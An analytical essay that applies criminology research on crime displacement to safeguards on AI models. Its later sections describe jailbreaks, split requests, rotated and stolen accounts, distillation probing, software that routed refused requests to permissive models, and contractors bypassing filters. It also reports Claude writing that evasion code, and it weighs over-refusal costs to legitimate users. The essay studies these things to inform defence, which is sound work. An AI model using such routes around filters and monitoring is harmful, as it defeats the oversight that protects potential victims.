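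In *The geographical movement of a crime*, Bowers and Johnson (2003) applied the quotient to burglary schemes in England and found that diffusion was more likely than displacement where burglary fell. Ratcliffe and Breen found diffusion around areas of Camden, New Jersey, where the police had added patrols.

### The Jersey City study

Most researchers who looked for displacement did so as an afterthought, in studies designed to test whether a measure worked. In *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010) describe what they believed was the first study with displacement as its main subject. They chose two small areas of Jersey City, one known for street prostitution and the other for drugs and violence. They looked for crimes that people commit for money because they assumed that offenders who needed an income would feel pressure to continue.

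The police then concentrated on the two areas. They arrested prostitutes and their clients, fenced off a wooded spot, sent nine narcotics officers to an area that had previously had two, and prosecuted 21 repeat violent offenders. Two rings of blocks surrounded each area, and officers had orders not to do anything extra there. Trained observers recorded what they saw on single blocks in more than 6,000 sessions of 20 minutes each.

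In the first month, visible prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70% and visible drug activity by 55%. Prostitution also fell in the surrounding blocks, by 38% to 64% after adjustment for citywide trends, and most of these declines were statistically significant. Drug activity in the rings around the other area fell by 33% to 80%, but there had been so little of it that chance could explain the declines.

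Interviews help explain why so few people moved. Only six of the 51 people interviewed after arrests in the drug area said they had moved their business, and only three of the prostitutes said the same. Most lived near where they worked and knew whom to turn to for help. Dealers also expected violence if they tried to sell in someone else's territory.

Changing method was more common. Some prostitutes began arranging meetings with clients in advance instead of waiting on the street. The observers could count only what happened in public, so part of the decline they recorded, perhaps including some of the apparent diffusion, may have been prostitution moving out of sight. Arrests probably explain some of the apparent diffusion too, since people taken off the streets could no longer offend in the surrounding blocks either.

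The study also had no comparison areas, only citywide figures for emergency calls. Andresen adds that the next-best place to offend may be on the other side of town, where nobody was watching. The study is still good evidence that offenders do not automatically move around the corner, even when they need the money.

### What the reviews counted

*Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. Many of these looked for several kinds of side effect, so the review contains more than 570 tests. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data to calculate an overall result, spatial displacement tended to be smaller than the direct benefit.

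The breakdown below comes from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

| Kind | Tests | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

The overall balance between displacement and diffusion depends heavily on the first row, place. Without it, displacement appeared in 84 of the remaining 300 tests (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). The familiar conclusion that diffusion is at least as common as displacement therefore rests on the results for place. These counts don't measure how much crime moved in each case.

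Later reviews of policing mostly support the geographical finding. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, collected 78 tests in which police concentrated on small places with a lot of crime. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of them, and nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. Researchers evaluating a British programme for deprived neighbourhoods found diffusion in 23% of 383 surrounding zones, displacement in 2% and neither in the rest.

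In a large experiment, the city of Bogotá, Colombia, increased police patrols and services such as street cleaning and lighting on high-crime streets. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that the direct effects were modest and that crime, especially property crime, seemed to move to neighbouring streets. According to a later summary of the paper, the two policies together could not have cut the city's total crime by more than 2% or 3%. There was some inconclusive evidence of a 5% fall in murder and rape.

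Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive are displaced more easily than crimes of passion. A thief deterred by a patrol will still want money tomorrow, whereas a fight that a patrol prevents may never happen. If this is right, planned attacks should resemble theft more than brawls, and we should expect more displacement from them than the averages imply.

CREST's review covers studies published up to March 2021 and gives much higher figures for both effects. Of the 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found some, and of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion, 30 (91%) found it. CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely, but the percentages are a poor basis for comparison. Researchers may routinely check for displacement but report on diffusion mainly when they have already noticed it. If so, most studies that report on diffusion would find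 it even if it were fairly rare.

### What these studies are likely to miss

Researchers have tested most often for displacement to a new place, which is the easiest kind to find. In the Guerette and Bowers review, nearly half the tests concerned place, and fewer than one in ten concerned method. Police already record where a crime happened, but finding a change of method means comparing how people committed the crimes. A change of offence is also hard to find, because offenders could switch to almost any other crime.

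Even complete displacement can be hard to detect if it spreads out. Andresen imagines nine neighbourhoods in a square grid. The middle one averages ten crimes a month and the eight around it average five each. A police operation halves crime in the middle, but the other five crimes move to five of the neighbours, one to each. A rise from five crimes to six would be hard to notice, because if crimes occur independently, a count that averages five normally varies by about two from month to month. Adding the eight neighbours together doesn't help much, because their total rises from 40 to 45 and a total that averages 40 normally varies by about six.

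Pease made the same point about types of offence. If some burglars turn to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, each increase is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Studies can also miss displacement, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, when offenders move to another police force's territory or to crimes that victims rarely report, such as shoplifting. National totals avoid some of these difficulties if there are few alternatives and officials count them all, as with the British suicide figures after the change in domestic gas.

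Most evaluations also last less than two years, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*. That is long enough to detect burglars moving to another street, but may be too short to detect criminals switching to a type of crime they first have to learn.

The reviews justify some confidence that displacement is not inevitable, but they probably underestimate its size, especially for skilled and determined offenders. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects career criminals to displace more than opportunists because they are more motivated and more willing to learn new skills. Research on such offenders is scarcer, and its results are more mixed.

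### Airport screening and other terrorist attacks

American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell steeply. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined whether terrorists had switched to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts the number of each kind of attack from the earlier numbers of every kind. They then tested whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. The method allows for the possibility that kidnappings rise because hijackings have fallen.

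Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnappings. They also found that, over the long run, fortifying US embassies led attackers to seize buildings and hostages less often but carry out more assassinations. This is displacement of both method and target, and some of it was probably malign, since assassinations always kill someone and most hijackings ended without deaths.

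The evidence that the detectors caused these changes is weaker than the clear pattern suggests. The data cover only 20 quarters before the detectors arrived, and terrorism was changing quickly for other reasons. In February 1973, a month after screening began, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which removed a favourite destination. Some of the fall in hijackings and some of the rise in other attacks might have happened without the detectors.

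In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005), Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero assembled records of 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003. They separated terrorists from other hijackers, many of whom wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba. The measures they studied, including metal detectors, significantly reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists.

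This complicates the evidence for substitution, because if terrorists went on hijacking aircraft at much the same rate, the detectors can't have pushed many of them into kidnapping. But the two studies used different data and different definitions of terrorism, and failing to find a significant effect does not prove that there was none. The studies agree that the overall fall in hijackings is a poor guide to how the most committed hijackers responded.

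Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley (2006) tried to settle such questions in *Are Counter-Terrorism Strategies Effective?*, a systematic review. They found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, but only seven contained a reasonably rigorous evaluation of a counter-terrorism measure. The evaluations of airport screening again suggested that it led to fewer hijackings and possibly more attacks of other kinds. Enders and Sandler contributed to much of this small literature, so it is not independent confirmation.

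### Chip cards and online fraud

Data on payment card fraud are better, because banks record how much they lose and how. Britain introduced cards with a chip and a PIN between 2003 and 2006. A thief could no longer use a stolen card in most shops by forging a signature, and the chip was far harder to copy than the magnetic stripe. The losses in the table come from the British card industry's annual reports.

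| Losses on British cards (£ million) | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, telephone and mail order | 151 | 328 | 221 |
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 |
| Cards lost, stolen or intercepted in the post | 187 | 64 | 61 |
| Identity theft | 37 | 47 | 23 |
| Total (before rounding) | 505 | 610 | 341 |

The PIN was meant to reduce losses from lost, stolen and intercepted cards, and these fell by £123 million between 2004 and 2008. But losses from remote purchases, where nobody can check the chip, rose by £177 million over the same period. If chip-and-PIN cards caused all of that rise, displacement was larger than the gain.

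They probably did not cause all of it, because people were also buying much more online. Between 2000 and 2008, British online shopping grew almost twelvefold, from £3.5 billion to £41.2 billion, while fraud on purchases made at a distance grew only four and a half times. Some fraudsters surely moved from shops to the internet, but the yearly totals don't show how many were newcomers.

Counterfeiting is the clearer case of adaptation. British cards kept a magnetic stripe so that they would work abroad, and criminals copied the stripe and used the copies in countries that had not yet adopted chips. Losses on British cards used abroad rose from about £93 million in 2004 to £230 million in 2008. Moving abroad let criminals keep using an old method, but only while some countries lacked chips. Counterfeit losses had collapsed by 2011 as more countries adopted chips and banks improved their checks.

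The result depends on when it is measured. By 2008 total losses had risen by a fifth, and a researcher who stopped then might have called the new cards a failure. By 2011 losses were a third below their 2004 level. In the German motorcycle figures, too, an early rise in car theft later disappeared. Fraudsters adapted to the chip and banks then adapted to the fraudsters, so an evaluation that covers only one round of adaptation can mislead in either direction.

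### Takedowns of services that sell website attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Booter services sell these attacks for a few tens of dollars a month, often to people who could not carry one out themselves. Police in several countries have seized these services' websites and arrested their operators, so researchers can compare the number of attacks before and after.

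*Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) used five years of attack records to measure the effects of interventions against booter services, which sell denial-of-service attacks. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Closing a single service reduced attacks only briefly. Broader disruption reduced them for longer. When a popular hacking forum closed its market for booter services, attacks worldwide fell for 13 weeks. After the FBI seized a group of services and arrested people in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

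This fits the rule that displacement depends on the available substitutes. If one service disappears, a customer can replace it with a web search and another $20. But if most of the well-known services disappear together, he has to find one he has never heard of and decide whether it is a scam or a police trap.

For about six months from the end of 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper approach, buying search advertisements that warned people looking for booter services that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during that period, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. This comparison suggests that many customers were casual enough to be deterred by a warning, though it was not an experiment.

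A larger campaign began in December 2022, and its effect was again temporary. Anh Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that more than half the services seized in the first wave returned under new addresses, typically within a day. All the services seized in a second wave came back, typically within two days. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for no more than six weeks, and the second had hardly any effect.

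The operators replaced their websites almost at once, but the services that came back lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. The number of attacks soon recovered, so many customers had presumably found other services, or new customers had taken their place. Vu and colleagues also found from conversations on forums and chat channels that users felt less safe and that some operators had left the business.

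These totals may overstate the temporary falls. Collier and colleagues counted attacks that used one common technique, bouncing traffic off other people's servers. The only significant drop that Vu and colleagues found was in a similar class of attacks. In such data, a customer who switched to a service using a different technique would appear to have stopped.

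## How safeguards on AI models change what attackers do

Someone whom an AI model refuses can look for another model, just as a booter service's customers can look for another service when the police close it. There seem to be no published measurements of how many people switch models after a refusal. But AI companies have begun to describe the people who try to get around their safeguards, and these accounts include examples of most kinds of displacement.

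### What a blocked user can do

The examples in the table come from the September 2026 report in which Anthropic described the misuse it had stopped.

| Response | Kind of displacement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | None | Hard to observe |
| Reword the request or split it into parts | Method | The operators of a Malaysian election-manipulation platform negotiated milder wording after refusals |
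| Open new accounts or use someone else's | Method | A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts |
| Use an older model or a rival's | Place | A platform for virologists sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model |
| Run a model on one's own machines | Place | A Chinese military researcher did this alongside Claude, though not necessarily because of refusals |
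| Work without AI | Method | Rocket builders in Yemen had a simulation toolkit that did not depend on Claude |
| Settle for a different harm | Offence | A propagandist in the Central African Republic cited anonymous sources after Claude refused to name real people as militants |

When a user stops asking, a company that sees only its own service can't tell whether they gave up or moved to a rival's model.

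Switching models can be seen as a change of place, if the model is treated as a guarded location, or equally as a change of method, since the attacker is replacing a tool. The comparison between models and the neighbourhoods in crime studies fails in one respect, because a burglary does as much harm in the next street as in this one, whereas a request to another model does no harm by itself, and the attack that follows may do less harm if that model is weaker. Pushing attackers onto weaker models can therefore reduce harm, which makes it benign displacement, even if every attacker switches.

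One of Anthropic's biological cases seems to fit this description. A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, which could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain or help someone create one. Anthropic's filters block such work on its stronger models. The researcher used Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5, both from its weakest class, and Anthropic judged that they provided mainly clerical help. It credits the filters with confining him to these models, but doesn't report that he tried a stronger one first. (It also doesn't claim that he meant any harm.)

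### Adding effort and adding risk

Refusals and filters make misuse harder, while monitoring and identity checks make it riskier for the attacker. Filters, which developers usually call classifiers, are separate AI systems that check requests and answers, so a user who has talked the model into helping still has to get past them. A ban adds effort if the user can easily open another account, but is closer to a penalty if they can't.

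OpenAI uses all of these for Astra. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and it monitors those users across several conversations to catch people who split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Stricter limits for suspects depend on the company suspecting the right people.

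When the filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic did this mainly to spare legitimate users an outright refusal, but in doing so it also chose where a blocked attacker is most likely to go. Clarke's list of techniques includes "deflecting offenders", for instance by giving graffiti writers a board of their own. An attacker who gets a mediocre answer from Opus 4.8 has less reason to switch to a model that nobody monitors, and Anthropic can keep watching him.

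Before release, people seeking a reward spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works for nearly any forbidden request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one. Anthropic doubts that anyone can prevent such jailbreaks completely. It wants them to require enough time and resources that it can notice them before attackers use them widely.

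On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. A jailbreak had prompted the controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). When Fable returned on 1 July, it had a new filter that blocked that technique more than 99% of the time. That result is reassuring only about the known technique, and attackers may use a different one next.

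### Vetted access

Attackers and defenders can make the same request of a model, so companies have begun to give trusted customers versions with fewer restrictions. OpenAI started a pilot in February 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it was putting less weight on limiting what its models do and more on verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes the programme's two current levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red also covers more advanced and offensive tasks. Anthropic's equivalent is Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

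Anthropic's biological cases show why content filters alone are not enough. Two researchers used its models to redesign venoms and toxins largely unhindered, because the filters were built to keep novices away from known weapons and the work could equally lead to painkillers. A third customer had Opus 5 draft a grant application on the immune defences of poxviruses in about an hour. A company can't infer intent by filtering technical questions, but it can at least find out which laboratory is asking by checking the customer's identity.

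But vetted access gives attackers something new to steal. Anthropic reports that several groups tried to reach restricted models through its suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted customers. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to get an unreleased Claude model.

### Refused requests and prevented attacks

OpenAI's figures of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol are the shares of requests refused, not of attackers stopped. An attacker can try again after a refusal, so refusals alone would delay him without stopping him. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success against Astra, he would need about 12 attempts on average, compared with two or three against Sol.

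Refusals are more effective when combined with bans. Suppose there is some chance that the company closes a user's account after each refusal. The table shows how likely the user is to get one forbidden answer before that happens.

| Chance that a refusal leads to a ban | Model that refuses 59% | Model that refuses 91.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 93% | 65% |
| 20% | 78% | 32% |

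An attack usually needs more than one answer. With a 20% chance of a ban, someone who needs ten forbidden answers would use up about four accounts on the first model and 22 or 23 on the second. Whether that stops them depends on what an account costs them. Needing that many accounts would probably stop a curious teenager, but the Bangladeshi operator already had 29.

Real attempts are not independent, which could help or hurt the attacker. Once he finds wording that works, he can reuse it until the company notices and blocks it. OpenAI chose the jailbreaks in its test set, so the refusal rate against new ones could be lower. But the figure appears to cover only the model's own refusals, and filters may catch some of what the model lets through.

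None of this shows how many attacks the safeguards prevented. A refused request might have come from a penetration tester, a curious student, or a criminal who soon got the same help elsewhere. To count prevented attacks, a company would need to know how many of the people it refused meant harm, how many of those found a substitute, and how much worse the substitute was.

### Why the most protected models show so little misuse

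None of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or the Mythos models, except for one case in which a company tried to copy a model's abilities.

The safeguards may have deterred attackers or made misuse too laborious. They may instead have pushed attackers to other models, and Fable's record would look just as clean. Price may also have kept attackers away, since Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text, often a short word), and routine crime may not need the best model. But price matters little to people who use stolen accounts.

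Timing probably explains a good deal. Allowing for the suspension described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable was publicly available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and Mythos was never publicly available. Suppose Anthropic had found 40 cases spread evenly over the period, and attackers had used Fable in a tenth of those that occurred while it was available. Even if the safeguards did nothing, we would expect only about one case involving Fable, with about a 40% chance of none.

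Finally, Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Attackers skilled enough to get past Fable's filters may also be better at hiding, and an investigation of August activity might not have finished by September. But Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, which should make misuse easier to find on Fable than on its other models.

The best direct evidence that safeguards move attackers to other models is the case of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company. Zhipu wanted to train its own model on the hacking abilities of leading American ones, a practice called distillation. It first tried Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's employees switched specifically because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

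The safeguards worked on Fable, but the attempt continued elsewhere. Zhipu has a staff and a commercial goal, so it resembles the career criminals whom researchers expect to move elsewhere most often when blocked. Its case shows that displacement between models happens, but not how common it is among ordinary fraudsters.

The virologists' platform is a similar case with a different motive. It gave covert access to Claude to researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service, some of whom were working on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Its developers noticed that Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, so they built software that sent sensitive requests to a more permissive model. Before each release, they ran a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. This made displacement automatic, because researchers did not have to switch models themselves to avoid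 a refusal.

### Stolen keys and resold access

Programs identify themselves to an AI company with an API key, a secret code tied to a customer's account. Criminals look for keys that companies have accidentally left in public code or mobile apps, then use them or sell them through resellers. Anthropic points out that a stolen key gives an attacker computing power that someone else pays for and helps hide him, because his activity appears under the owner's name.

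Stolen keys defeat identity checks, bans and stricter limits for suspects, because these apply to the key's owner instead of the attacker. Refusals and filters still work because they respond to what the user asks. An attacker with a stolen key therefore needs nearly as much effort as before but faces much less risk. One ShinyHunters affiliate attacked other organisations for about three weeks with a key taken from a victim.

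Bans also have limited effect on anyone with a supply of accounts. Anthropic banned the virologists' platform in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down its relay networks, but the operator was back within days. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Booter services recovered from police seizures about as quickly. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can remove them together.

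Buying stolen access is risky. One group sold customers cheap access to "Claude" but gave them a different model, and its software stole their login details. If buyers come to expect this, some may decide that resold access is not worth the trouble, which would benefit AI companies.

### How long open-weight models lag behind

Developers can do least about attackers who switch to open-weight models, because users can remove those models' safeguards. In late 2025, open-weight models were estimated to be less than a year behind the best closed models in general ability, but the gap may be longer or shorter for a particular skill, such as finding zero-days. Running a large model also requires expensive hardware or a rented server, which is a bigger obstacle for a lone amateur than for a gang.

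Some attackers evidently find open models good enough, since the NCSC blamed cheap ones for part of the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. But the Chinese military researcher who ran a model on his own network kept using Claude too, so the model apparently didn't fully replace Claude for him.

If open-weight models keep lagging behind the leading ones, a safeguard on a leading model mostly delays attackers. Suppose it prevents ten serious attacks a month until an equally capable open-weight model appears. It would prevent 90 attacks with a nine-month lag, but only 30 with a three-month lag. The delay is more useful if defenders use it to fix flaws. Anthropic gave its strongest models to defenders first through Project Glasswing, which found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. When a software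 maker fixes a flaw during the lag, later attackers can't use it on updated machines. People's vulnerability to a new virus can't be fixed as quickly, so the same delay may achieve less in biology.

Distillation may shorten the lag. Anthropic has attributed distillation campaigns against its models to seven Chinese companies since February 2026, and several of these companies publish open-weight models. A distilled model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards, and Anthropic found in its own research that it can gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even if the copied answers contain little about either subject. A filter that blocks only questions about weapons would therefore not stop these abilities from spreading, which is presumably why Fable's filters also screen for distillation.

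### Eleven months without filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic accidentally failed to apply its filters against biological weapons to the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

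When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises that paid people to try to misuse the model, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a few that might have had both harmful and harmless uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

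The contractors' good behavior doesn't show that the public would behave as well without filters. They were at work, under contracts with companies that knew who they were, and they had no particular reason to think the filters were off. Because offenders respond to the opportunities they perceive, the gap is weak evidence of what people would do if they knew about it.

The group is also too small to answer the question. If one person in a million would try to get help with a biological weapon, a group of 50,000 would contain no such person 95% of the time. Even if the contractors were a perfect sample of the public and the search missed nothing, finding no one among 50,000 would still be consistent with a rate as high as about one in 17,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million users could have nearly 6,000 such people.

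The search could have missed an attacker. Anthropic admits that one could probably have got a job at one of the contracting companies, most plausibly in the misuse exercises, where harmful questions would have looked normal. About 378 flagged conversations came from those exercises. If one of them was a real attempt at misuse and staff read 30 at random, there was a 92% chance that they didn't read that one.

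In a second incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without biological filters. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks that anyone who claims to have beaten the filters may well have gone around them without a jailbreak. Anthropic says the gap makes it more likely that there are others it doesn't know about. Tests of how well a filter resists jailbreaks can't detect traffic that bypasses the filter.

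### Signs of wider benefits

A safeguard could also reduce misuse beyond the model it protects, most plausibly through shared information. Anthropic passes what it learns to other AI companies and to governments. It knew about the virologists' platform only because a filter had blocked a grant application, and the companies whose models the platform used as a fallback could then look for it too. When a Chinese studio ran fake dating profiles on several companies' models at once, Anthropic also told the other companies. Unlike the diffusion that Clarke and Weisburd described, which works by changing people's minds, this works by catching them elsewhere.

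Like the children who thought any bus might have a camera, criminals who can't tell which AI services keep records may avoid them all. Dupont and colleagues found that forum users worried about AI exposing them, which is consistent with this idea. But nobody has shown that a stricter safeguard at one company reduces misuse at another.

Skilled users can also test safeguards to find ways past them. One company that wanted to distil Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, to see which would work. Nearly all failed, and it built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded. Fable makes such testing easier by telling users when its filters have intervened. Hiding this would make it harder for attackers to tell which tricks had worked, but honest customers wouldn't know why an answer was poor.

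### The cost to legitimate users

Fable's filters initially intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and almost all of those sessions must have been harmless. Suppose 4% of a million sessions trigger the filters and ten of the million are malicious. Even if the filters catch all ten, they also affect 39,990 harmless sessions, or about 4,000 for each malicious one. This ratio may be acceptable if the ten could lead to thousands of deaths, but it would be absurd if they involved only petty fraud.

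The burden of safeguards falls mostly on a few professions. At launch, Fable sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later retrained the biology filter to catch far fewer harmless requests. Security staff met high refusal rates across the leading models, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wants. Refusals can also weaken security, because a refusal that delays a repair by a week gives attackers an extra week to use the flaw. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, raised the same concern about Fable's shutdown in June.

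Safeguards can also push legitimate users toward workarounds. The operators of the virologists' platform told Claude that their evasion software was a remedy for excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code. That description may have been accurate for many of the platform's customers. A filter that frustrates enough honest scientists creates a market for ways around it, and people with worse intentions can use that market too.

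### The marginal-risk argument

Given all these substitutes, a developer might question whether safeguards are worth having. If a rival offers an equally capable model without them, an attacker whom the developer refuses can switch and lose nothing, while the safeguards still inconvenience the developer's honest customers. OpenAI's framework partly accepts this reasoning in its clause about less careful competitors.

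The argument is weaker for casual attackers, who may give up at a small obstacle even when they have other options. German joyriders stole fewer motorcycles after the country began fining people who rode without a helmet, although they could have bought one. Attackers blocked from a frontier model may also have no equal substitute for some months.

The argument also leads to a bad result when every company acts on it. Suppose four companies have equally good models, and 100 attackers will use any of them that is unprotected. If 80 of the attackers would give up only once all four models were protected, the first three companies to add safeguards would prevent no attacks. Each company can truthfully say that its own safeguard is useless while another model is unprotected, but if all four add none for that reason, all 100 attacks go ahead. In the booter studies, closing one service similarly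 achieved little, but closing many at once reduced attacks for weeks. This is a case for common standards, or at least for a company adding safeguards because it expects others to follow.

A harder objection to safeguards is that they might make things worse by pushing attackers to other models. A company can monitor, ban and report an attacker who uses its own service, but it loses sight of one who moves to an open-weight model. If that model is nearly as good, the refusal has achieved very little. This seems a good reason to monitor some low-level misuse quietly before acting on it, or to fall back to a weaker model, as Fable does. But it is a weak argument for helping with the most serious attacks, because the harm from one success would outweigh the value of a great deal of observation.

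### A study that could measure displacement

The disagreement is largely about a quantity that AI companies could measure. A developer planning a stricter safeguard could introduce it in stages while researchers track the effects on its service and on its rivals'.

The developer could stage the rollout by topic. For example, if it wants stricter filters for 12 kinds of fraud and ordinary hacking, it could draw lots to decide in which quarter each topic gets them. Topics still waiting would serve as the control area. The neighbouring area would be the same topics on rival models, where the companies would count suspicious users without having to identify them to one another. Every topic must keep its existing protection throughout, and the study should leave out biological weapons, because nobody should delay a needed safeguard there for research.

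All the companies would have to use the same detector and keep it unchanged, or better detection would look like a rise in misuse. They should count people rather than requests where they can, since one frustrated user may send 50.

The displacement quotient from crime research would then apply directly. Suppose suspicious users on the newly protected topics fall from 2,000 to 1,200, those on the control topics stay at 10,000, and those on rival models rise from 1,000 to 1,300. The quotient is (0.13 − 0.10) ÷ (0.12 − 0.20), or about −0.38, so three-eighths of the 800 missing users have moved to rivals. The other 500 may have given up, but some may have moved to open-weight models or learned to avoid detection.

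Researchers could set up decoy computers that record attacks, and follow criminal forums to see which tools people recommend. Victims' reports would help show whether attacks became rarer. The study should run for at least a year, because chip-card fraud and German car theft both looked quite different after a few years from how they looked at first. Criminals might also move to topics that don't have the stricter filters yet, which would inflate the control figures and make the safeguard look better than it is.

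Some evidence may already exist from the retirement of older models. When Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4, the bird flu researcher moved to Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic should be able to see from its records what other suspicious users did that week. If its rivals checked their own records for the same dates, they could estimate how many of the missing users had moved to them. Fable's suspension in June is less promising. Like the change in domestic gas, it affected everyone at once, for reasons unrelated to any one user's behaviour. But Fable had been available for only a few days, so few people could have come to depend on it, and rivals may have seen little change.

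## Whether the two-tier split holds, and what could replace it

The harm a safeguard prevents depends largely on what else the attacker could use. OpenAI's two tiers instead sort capabilities by whether the route to harm already existed. This distinction may still be a good way to decide how early a company needs safeguards, and there are serious arguments for it.

### The case for treating new routes separately

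People learn to deal with an attack by experiencing it. After years of ransomware, insurers can estimate how often it happens, many hospitals have rehearsed what to do, and engineers have examples for training their detection software. They have none of this for an attack that nobody has carried out.

With a familiar attack, a company is also more likely to get a warning before a catastrophe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone manages it on a large scale, and a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. If criminals carry out ten break-ins costing $10 million each before the company reacts, the losses come to $100 million. With a new route, the first successful attack might be the catastrophe, so the safeguards would have to be ready beforehand.

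The legal scholar Kevin Frazier makes a similar case for legislation in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. He wants lawmakers to concentrate on capabilities that let malicious actors do what was previously impossible or impractical. He thinks existing law, with modest changes, can largely handle intensified versions of old problems, such as more convincing fake videos. This narrower focus would also spare what he calls "boring AI", such as scheduling software, from rules whose costs fall hardest on small companies.

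These arguments support earlier safeguards against attacks that defenders aren't ready for, but such attacks aren't always new. A small hospital may have no plan for ransomware, which is decades old, while a hospital with good offline backups may recover easily from a program that encrypts its files in a new way.

### Why one capability can fall in either tier

To choose a tier, an evaluator has to decide whether the route a model helps with existed before. That depends on which features two attacks must share to count as the same route. OpenAI's general definitions don't specify those features, so an evaluator can put the same capability in either tier and be consistent with the definitions.

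Frazier's leading example of a leap is AI that gives people without much scientific training access to biological weapons, which only advanced state programmes used to have. OpenAI puts help for novices with known weapons in its lower tier. Neither is mistaken, because Frazier is looking mainly at who gains access and OpenAI at whether the weapon is known. Frazier accepts that what counts as a leap is disputable. He thinks software that infers a pregnancy from someone's purchases, or an illness from their web searches, is one, but says that reasonable people might see only a stronger form of an old privacy problem.

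A company could try to separate known routes from new ones with a list. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* labels each scenario by actor, target and vector, and an evaluator could call a route known if that combination had occurred before. With three kinds of actor, three kinds of target and four vectors, there would be 36 routes to check.

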